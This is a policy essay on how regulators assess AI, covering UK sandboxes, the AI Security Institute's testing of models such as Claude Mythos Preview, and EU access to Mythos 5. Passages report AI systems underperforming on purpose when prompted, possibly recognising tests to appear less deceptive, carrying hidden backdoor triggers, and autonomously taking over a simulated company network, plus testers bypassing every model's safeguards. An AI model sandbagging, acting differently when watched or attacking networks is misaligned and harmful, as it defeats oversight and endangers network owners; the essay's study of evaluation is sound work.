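The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting with AI. *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase*, by the platform's supplier, NayaOne, describes teams working with realistic but non-sensitive data and no connection to live systems. The FCA can therefore learn what firms hope to build, but not how the products treat real customers.

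AI Live Testing comes later in a product's development. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) invites firms with mature prototypes they expect to deploy soon. Entry is voluntary and competitive. Advai (2025), the FCA's London-based technical partner, counted 52 applications for the first cohort, which began in October 2025. The FCA chose seven firms. *Live Updates*, a regulatory monitoring page, lists Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows among them.

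In April 2026 the FCA announced eight more participants, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and, again, Scottish Widows. Their products include AI support for people choosing investments. Testing is due to finish at the end of 2026, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI*.

Advai specialises in automated checks of AI systems and helps the firms work out how to manage risks and monitor a model in use. Its staff may well work more directly with the models than FCA officials do. The FCA's role is mainly regulatory, and it may give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement, according to Faculty's *FCA to pilot AI Live Testing initiative for UK financial firms*.

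Even the firm may know little about the model inside its product. Before launching AI Live Testing, the FCA asked for comments on its plans and got 67 responses, 15 of them from firms it regulates. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) records complaints that suppliers cannot or will not disclose known biases and margins of error, and that they continuously update large models in ways users cannot see. A bank in that position has only black-box access to a model it bought, and an FCA official reading the bank's results has even less direct access.

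The FCA published its first substantial findings in October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from both programmes, ordinary supervision and discussions with industry. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), describes the document as helping firms apply existing rules to AI. It came out a year after live testing began, which is quick for a regulator. But it draws on much more than the two sandboxes, so it is weak evidence that they changed the FCA's thinking.

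### Seven products in the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock in April 2024 with a pilot that produced four case studies. The Airlock's second phase received 51 applications and accepted seven. About three quarters of the applicants were small or very small businesses, and 14% of the applications were for products already on the market.

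| Product | What it does | Tested outside a workshop? |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations | Yes |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | Yes |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Examines tissue slides for signs of cancer | Yes |
| Octopath | Examines tissue slides for signs of cancer | No |
| Nu and Aegis | Coach people who are losing weight, and check the coach's messages for safety | No |
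| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | No |
| DeepX AI | Helps decide which skin lesions need urgent attention | No |

For the last four, the Airlock consisted of planning and a workshop where experts discussed scenarios. The other three had "real-world" testing, but it used retrospective or synthetic data and stayed separate from decisions about patients' care, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) adds that the firms carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. The agency helped frame the hypotheses and advised on methods.

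### TORTUS from application to report

TORTUS transcribes a recorded consultation and uses a language model to draft a note, which the clinician has to review. Its maker, Tortus AI, self-certified it as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, on the grounds that it only helps with documentation.

Applications opened on 23 June 2025 and closed three weeks later. After interviews, the MHRA sent offers in September, and the successful firms joined in October. They spent most of the rest of the year writing test plans with the agency's technical team. Testing began around the new year, and the workshops took place in February 2026. In July, the MHRA published the firms' case studies, which are the Airlock's nearest equivalent to exit reports.

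Tortus AI wanted to know when a note-taking tool starts to do the work of a higher-risk device, which it called "drift". Language models sometimes add statements that nobody made, and an invented statement about a patient's history could affect a diagnosis. Software split each note into chunks and compared them with the consultation. It sent every unsupported chunk to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which gave separate yes-or-no answers on whether the chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If any answer was yes, the whole note counted as drifting.

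The firm ran the same consultations with two safeguards on and off. One, the Shell, removes or revises unsupported statements in a draft. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens anything the clinician types, such as a request for a treatment plan.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
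| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail clearly helped in the simulated consultations, where testers always added a risky or misleading instruction. In real consultations, it had no statistically significant effect. Clinicians typed into the box in only 15% of them and rarely tried to manipulate the system. Laboratory testing alone could not have revealed this difference. The MHRA concluded that a firm relying on artificial tests may prepare for conditions that seldom arise and overlook the messiness of ordinary use.

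The programme report says 39% of real notes showed out-of-scope performance, but that figure may include many notes in which the tool invented a statement without practising medicine. In the case study, the share of chunks with no support in the consultation is almost identical to the share counted as out-of-scope, or "drift". With both safeguards off, 3.0% of chunks in real notes were unsupported and 2.9% counted as drift. With both on, the figures were 1.1% and 1.2%. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-5.2 seems to have treated nearly every invented statement as a possible influence on care. One of its examples was a line advising the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, which is a real error if nobody gave that advice, but not a diagnosis.

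So the 39% is probably close to the share of notes containing any invented statement at all. Small error rates add up over a whole note. If a note has 17 chunks and each has an independent 2.9% chance of drifting, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.971¹⁷ ≈ 39%

A company could truthfully advertise the smaller number and a critic could truthfully quote the larger one.

An official would normally read some of the notes to see what the drift amounted to. Nobody could do this for the real consultations because, to protect patients, Tortus AI ran them through a parallel copy of its system that neither stored the notes nor showed them to the researchers. But the simulated consultations came mostly from public datasets, so MHRA staff could have run some of them through TORTUS and checked GPT-5.2's judgements themselves. An afternoon would have been enough to see whether the drift measure actually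 captured drift.

Tortus AI also had an interest in the outcome. It recommended that all makers of such products consider systems for reducing invented content, and it already has one. But it also reported that drift could push its own product into the higher-risk Class IIa, and that nobody independently checks how makers of self-certified devices monitor them. A firm that only wanted good publicity would probably have left those points out.

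Some of the Airlock's advisers thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, though clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee this themselves. If each unsupported chunk counts as an error, TORTUS narrowly missed that standard with both safeguards on. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check notes less carefully as they came to trust the tool, so the MHRA now advises firms to monitor human review over a product's life. Hospital Management reported that the pilot had already raised the problem of excessive reliance. Neither the advisers' standard nor the concern about less careful checking was based on measurements of how clinicians behaved.

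### Exit reports under Article 57

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm CMS. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU passed in July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the law-firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). CMS also describes a plan for the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox from 2028. These sandboxes deal with a firm's AI system and are separate from the AI Office's power to test general-purpose models.

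The exit report distinguishes the EU sandboxes from the British programmes. Under Article 57, the national authority writes a report on what the firm did in the sandbox, the results and the lessons. The firm may use it as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it positively into account. Having to put its conclusions in writing could make the authority look more closely at the evidence.

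The European Commission and the board of national representatives can see a sandbox exit report only if the firm agrees, and the public can see it only if both the firm and the authority agree. Firms with good results have more reason to agree. If many of the others refuse, the published reports will make sandboxed products look better than they are, and legislators won't know how many reports are missing.

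Spain started well before the deadline, and its AI agency has published practical guides to the Act that draw on its pilot. These guides help firms comply but give officials elsewhere little idea of how particular systems performed. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), a July survey of early signs, still listed working sandboxes outside Spain and the first national exit reports as developments to watch for. By then, the EU's system had produced very little that outsiders could examine, though it may prove more informative than the British ones.

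### More influence than a reader, less contact than a user

Officials in a sandbox can influence a test before anyone runs it, which readers of a system card can't do. MHRA staff helped decide what Tortus AI would investigate and could raise questions during the work. This is a considerable advantage because many of the doubts about developers' reports concern the choice of tests, and a reader who objects after publication is too late to change which tests were run.

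But influencing the plan doesn't give officials any experience of the product. Someone who uses a note-taking tool for a day might notice problems that the plan didn't cover and the case study therefore leaves out, such as the tool handling accents badly or omitting what a relative said. Judging by the public record, the Airlock is mostly a way to get better written reports, and the same is probably true of AI Live Testing.

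One Airlock workshop suggests that officials may not always need hands-on access to a product. Participants gave weight to disclaimers and the wording of a product's stated purpose when they discussed products in the abstract, but relied far more on what the product did when they considered scenarios that specified its functions, users and clinical setting. In the case of Nu, a weight-loss coach, features that each seemed low-risk, such as remembering earlier conversations and using blood-test results, together made it look like a medical device. The participants included clinicians, firms and patient representatives as well as regulators, so the workshop did not test officials' judgement alone. Still, a detailed description was enough to change participants' minds without their using the product.

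### What regulators have changed

The strongest evidence that a sandbox can inform rules comes from outside AI. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes how firms planning to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, tested proposed requirements in its general sandbox. This gave the FCA evidence for its policy before the rules were final. The FCA also learns from the applications themselves. AI featured in 37% of them, up from 31% in 2025, and 92% of the firms were using its innovation services for the first time.

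The Airlock's second phase led to 31 recommendations, 13 of them addressed to the MHRA. They include guidance on when human review is meaningful, and legal provisions for approving planned software updates in advance. The MHRA is also passing the findings to a national commission on AI in healthcare, and Patient Safety Learning lists the Airlock among the commission's sources of evidence. The findings have therefore reached the people who advise on rules, but the rules may not change. Participants' most consistent complaint was that they wanted clearer guidance from the programme.

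### Small samples, closeness and implied approval

Seven products out of 51 applications, or seven firms out of 52, can't represent an industry, because the firms chose to apply and the regulators chose among them. A company with something to hide would have stayed away. A regulator would be seriously mistaken to use the TORTUS figures to estimate how often AI note-takers in general invent things. But regulators use sandboxes to find gaps in the rules, and one good example can establish that a gap exists. The TORTUS case is enough to show that a self-certified tool can put invented clinical content into notes, and that current guidance doesn't clearly explain how this affects the tool's classification.

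The concern that regulators may become too close to the firms they help is harder to dismiss. A regulator that has spent a year helping a bank launch a product may be reluctant to find fault with the product later, even if nobody intends to be lenient. Respondents to the FCA's consultation hoped for "regulatory comfort" and wanted the programme kept separate from supervision, while the FCA wants to give firms the confidence to invest.

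There is some evidence, though, that running a sandbox hasn't stopped the FCA from looking for problems. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA will act on AI failings it found at more than 200 firms. AI Live Testing has had only 15 places, so the FCA must have found most of these problems by other means. This doesn't show how it will treat sandbox participants. Keeping the sandbox team away from supervisors, as the respondents wanted, would reduce the pressure to go easy on a familiar firm, but it could also keep the team's findings from the supervisors, who need them most. Publishing any waivers and the unflattering results seems a better protection, because outsiders could then judge for themselves.

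Customers may also assume that a regulator has approved a product because it was in the regulator's sandbox. The MHRA tries to prevent this by stating that the case studies are the firms' own views and not its policy, but a hospital manager who reads only "AI Airlock participant" in a sales brochure won't see that statement. In the EU, an exit report is meant to count in the firm's favour. That is reasonable if the report covers the version on sale and the buyer's intended use, but AI products can change within months.

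### Who evaluates the programmes

The Airlock is the only one of these programmes to have had an independent evaluation, in both its pilot and its second phase. The MHRA appointed the research agency Woodnewton to assess the second phase and summarised the findings in its own report. Participants praised the open discussions and the management, but some found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people with more regulatory expertise. Technical experts wanted six to twelve months for testing, but the firms had about five.

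The FCA will assess AI Live Testing itself. Its evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027, after both cohorts have finished, according to the FCA's *FS25/5*.

Woodnewton used surveys, interviews and observation, and reported clear signs that the MHRA had learned from the programme. These methods can show that officials felt better prepared, but testing whether they had become better judges of AI products would require giving them an unfamiliar product's results and comparing their conclusions with those of colleagues who had never worked in the Airlock.

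## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

In the British sandboxes, firms ran the tests and officials mostly read the results. Government testing institutes have their own staff to run tests, often on models the public cannot use yet. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's American counterpart is a much smaller centre in the Commerce Department.

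### How the British institute tests a model

The simplest tests are question sets that software can grade. The institute has more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models beat the experts by up to 60% in relative terms, which is a score of about 61%, so they still missed roughly four questions in ten.

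Longer tasks, such as writing a protocol (the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment), are closer to real work. Language models grade each protocol on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. The institute then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grades.

It has also measured uplift against a comparison group, which NCITE's demonstrations and Anthropic's biology exercises lacked. Non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

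This figure is easy to misread because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 0.25, and multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%. If only 2% succeeded, the same ratio would raise the rate to about 9%. An official who hears "4.7 times the odds" should ask for the two percentages, because the two cases might call for different policies.

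Specialists at the institute also try to get around models' safeguards, and they succeeded with every system they tested. This is getting harder, at least for some kinds of request. One model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier, a change from minutes to several hours according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

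### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how testers worked up from small puzzles to a long attack.

The puzzles were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute sorts them into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, expert, Mythos Preview had five attempts at each task and could use up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. It succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

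Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack requires many skills in the right order, so the institute built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack.

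Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Excluding the three complete runs, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even the low end is worrying for anyone defending a network, because an attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

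That calculation assumes nobody notices the failures, and nobody could on this range, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but the institute could not tell whether well-defended systems were at risk. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery.

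An official worried about hospitals could conclude from this that if a criminal already has a foothold in a small hospital's poorly defended network, the model could plausibly take over the rest of it with little human help. The official could not conclude whether a large hospital with a competent security team is safe. An afternoon of prompting the model would not support even the first conclusion, because someone has to build a test network and check each step.

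### What deeper access would add

Testers at an institute can still be limited by black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called it the necessary minimum, which is compatible with that view.

Deeper access matters most for ruling out a danger. For example, a backdoor might make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular eight-letter string. There are about 209 billion such strings (26⁸), so ordinary prompting is unlikely to find the right one. A tester who can examine the network's internal activity can also look for signs of the backdoor there.

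In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things that people tend to conflate: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What testers can find |
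|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries before release, including to versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Risky topics in the training data, the standing instructions, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of dangerous abilities |
| 2 | Further training on the testers' own data; word probabilities; the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, and with what settings | At least 20 business days | Abilities that prompting misses, and weak points in the filters |
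| 3 | Viewing and changing internal activity; full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities or behaviours, and signs of deliberate underperformance |

Even level 1 gives a tester much more access than a legislator gets from a public chatbot. A tester who can switch off the filters can tell whether a model refused to write an exploit or was unable to write one.

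The word probabilities at level 2 save a great deal of work. To rule out a one-in-1,000 chance that a model gives a certain reply, a tester who only sees outputs needs about 3,000 trials. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact reply from its parts:

log P(reply) = Σ log P(wordᵢ | prompt and earlier words)

The method requires a single pass through the reply, but it works only for a reply the tester has specified. Because a model can word a harmful answer in countless ways, testers still have to sample the model's replies.

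A little further training on relevant examples can bring out an ability that a poor test score hides. The institute found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when a prompt tells them to, although it had seen no model do so spontaneously. Charnock and colleagues count this kind of training as grey-box access when testers do it without full control of the model, so a promise of "grey-box" access may include more than an official expects.

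The case for level 3 is less certain. It rests largely on experiments with open models because, as far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public sources, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on closed ones. They think companies can clearly provide level 2 access now. Deeper access carries security risks, which they think companies can reduce by keeping the model on their own servers.

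Government testers have had access somewhere between the first two levels. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the filters' scores. This is good access for testing safeguards, but it doesn't mean the institutes could examine the underlying models as closely.

### Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

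The British institute and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, according to a footnote by Charnock and colleagues, whose main text gives the figure as one week. The testers had about a quarter of the minimum of 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

Testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, because they can't design new ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Apollo worried that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested. Checking that would take new tests or a close reading of transcripts, and a week leaves little time for either.

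Charnock and colleagues call level 1 current best practice, but Sonnet 4.5's testers got less time than it requires. They also found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. More recent arrangements may be better, but METR had only ten business days with Opus 5.5 in 2026, half the 20 set out in the code.

### The version tested and the version released

Starting tests earlier gives testers more time, but developers keep changing a model until they release it. A test that starts 20 business days before release may therefore cover a different version from the one customers get.

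After its April results, the institute received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, so an official who had read only the April results would have underestimated the newer one.

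Some of the change could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes against six would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Testers would need about 42 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, with the usual 5% false-positive rate. Each attempt can use 100 million tokens, so repeating this for every late change would be expensive.

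As a less demanding remedy, testers could state the exact version and the dates of testing with every published result, and rerun a few of the most informative tasks on the final version. The reruns would catch a large jump, though not a small one. METR at least disclosed that its summary for Mythos 5.2 concerned an early snapshot.

A published result should also state whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, because testing the model's abilities requires a different version from testing its safeguards.

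### British testing depends on goodwill

The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In the opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, but warn that this testing is under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill.

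In return, companies can get free advice from people skilled at breaking their products. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The arrangement could also make the institute reluctant to embarrass a company whose next model it wants to test. The institute did report that every system had weaknesses, and there is no public evidence that it has softened a result for this reason, but outsiders have few ways to check.

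Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want firmer arrangements. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, says the gaps in British law include the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that within weeks the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing because Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already stated in October that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

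Reynolds has a point, since a company facing an unwelcome test might launch later in Britain or not at all. The likelihood depends on how much the company values British customers, which nobody has tested. The voluntary system also has a weakness, which became obvious in September when another government asked the companies to wait.

### An American centre that stopped publishing

The American system is voluntary too. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department and to follow government guidelines on testing. The division, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

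*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

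In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, which led to a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before public release. Officials finished the framework by 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller firms and developers of open models. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

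The organisations argue that secrecy favours the largest companies, which know what reviewers expect while their competitors have to guess. The British institute has good reason to withhold details of its most dangerous tasks, since people could misuse them. But publishing which models qualify, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result would not help anyone build a weapon. Without that information, a member of Congress can't tell whether "reviewed by the government" means a month of testing or a short meeting.

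The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts suggest closer White House involvement, and they rely on different unnamed sources.

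Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Neither account gives an example of an altered result, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one while the centre publishes nothing. The article contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, analyse the data and publish it.

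### Washington asks companies to keep models from British testers

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to include others. It did not give the model to the British institute, so British testers couldn't check Anthropic's results for the model before release, including its 245 working Firefox exploits.

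On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these three models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Cairncross, is also one of the two people due to oversee the American testers.

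A senior official told Politico that the reason for the request was that the developers are "American companies", and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. If the policy was already in force in the spring, it did not prevent the institute from testing Mythos Preview before deployment.

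The security argument is reasonable for a model that can break into networks, because each additional organisation with access could leak it. The argument is weaker for models that customers could already use, since the British institute could have bought access to those. It stood to lose testing time before release and access to versions without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues explain that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on use can prevent testers from running enough trials. The delay could also have harmed American users, who benefit when British testers find a weakness early.

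On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give the institute early access without going against the White House. The Straits Times published a Reuters report of the news, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had not received a response from Trump's representatives or either company. The institute had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by November, which is consistent with the Telegraph's report.

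The AI Security Institute had paused its most dangerous cyber tests after an incident in its own testing in August, and could resume most of its work only around 1 October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For part of September, Britain's specialists therefore lacked some of the newest models and could not run some of their most important tests on the models they had.

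### What reaches legislators and the public

British legislators receive the results of this testing mostly as published writing, and its usefulness depends on the type of publication. The Mythos Preview article names the model, gives the number of attempts and explains why the simulated network was easier than a real one, so a careful reader can work out the uncertainty. The AI Security Institute wrote its trends report to show general progress rather than to compare particular models or developers. The report is useful for deciding whether Parliament should discuss AI, but a regulator choosing which company to question would learn little from it.

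The AI Security Institute also publishes warnings that are hard to get any other way. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, based on pre-deployment tests, that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee.

These reports can go out of date quickly. The trends report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A minister planning a three-year cyber defence budget would reach very different conclusions from the two estimates.

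The tests also could establish only that Mythos Preview was very capable, not where its ability ended. The AI Security Institute had only six tasks in this set that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six on every attempt. The institute stated this limitation of its tests openly, but a legislator reading a summary of the summary might not see it.

British Members of Parliament can at least read the Mythos Preview results and ask the institute's director about them. The US government's reports stopped, and in August members of Congress were asking why.

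## How the EU got access to Mythos 5

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to order a developer to provide a model for testing, which the British institute cannot do. Less than six weeks later, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. The public record points to a deal that Anthropic could have declined, although the timing suggests that the new power worked.

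### Meetings without a model

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it let only vetted organisations use the model, through its Project Glasswing programme. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the restriction to the model's ability to find security flaws. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the goal was to secure critical software before similar capabilities became widely available. The early users included Britain's testers but no EU institution.

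By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while the talks with Anthropic were "good exchanges" that had not reached that stage.

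A journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had requested Mythos, and he avoided the question. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had refused a request or was still waiting for one, so Raconteur's headline, *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*, goes further than the evidence.

The Commission had not decided whether the model OpenAI offered, GPT-5.5 Cyber, would go to ENISA, to its own digital policy department, or to the AI Office. The choice mattered because ENISA mainly helps governments and companies defend their networks, while the AI Office has to judge whether developers are obeying the law. ENISA later received a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). It is unclear whether any EU official ever used GPT-5.5 Cyber.

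In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to ask that ENISA get access. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

### What officials could learn without access

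During these months, Commission officials could read Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and the British institute's results on the model, and they could question Anthropic's staff.

This was enough to justify a warning. Frank Elderson, a board member of the European Central Bank, told banks in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He had a point, because a bank doesn't need to know exactly how often a particular model succeeds to fix known flaws faster. In July, two months before it began testing Mythos 5, ENISA (2026) published recommendations for dealing with attacks at machine speed. The sources included blog posts by security companies, so ENISA was passing on other people's observations.

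Officials in Brussels could not choose the targets, however. The British tests used British ranges, and Anthropic's used software that Anthropic had picked, so the officials could not find out how the model would perform against the equipment in a particular European hospital or power station. They could ask Anthropic in a meeting, but they could not check the answer. Developers also write the confidential Model Reports that the AI Office receives, and until August the office had no power to compel anyone to add to them.

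### An offer, then an American ban

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, and the company then offered ENISA access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, so the EU was responsible for some of the delay that followed. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source close to the talks who said the priority was to agree on terms for "secure access". An ENISA source stressed nothing had been confirmed yet.

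Both sides had reasons for caution. Anthropic would be giving another organisation access to a model that could help attackers. On the European side, one question was how much access Anthropic could get to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online. El Venezolano Houston's *Anthropic autoriza que la agencia de ciberseguridad de la UE acceda* reports that the talks also covered guarantees that flaws found in European companies and banks would not leak.

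In June, the US government issued a directive barring anyone of foreign nationality from using Mythos 5 or its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide, and even its employees outside the United States could not use them. The government lifted the ban on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public again, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

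ENISA waited more than two months longer. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* notes that nobody has explained why. The Commission announced that ENISA had access 104 days after the San Francisco meeting. The ban began and ended in June, so it can account for at most 30 of those days. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes months of hard bargaining over how much ENISA could use the model. American approval may also have taken time after the formal ban ended, but that is a guess.

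The ban showed a limit to any European right of access. If the Commission had been able to demand access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Commission or the US government. The Commission could perhaps have fined the company, but a fine would not have given European testers access to the model.

### What Articles 91 and 92 allow

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission's enforcement powers are designed to escalate.

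| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information from a developer | Requests to several developers since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
| 93 | Require a developer to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

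Article 91 lets the AI Office require companies to hand over documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives technical documentation as an example. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one too.

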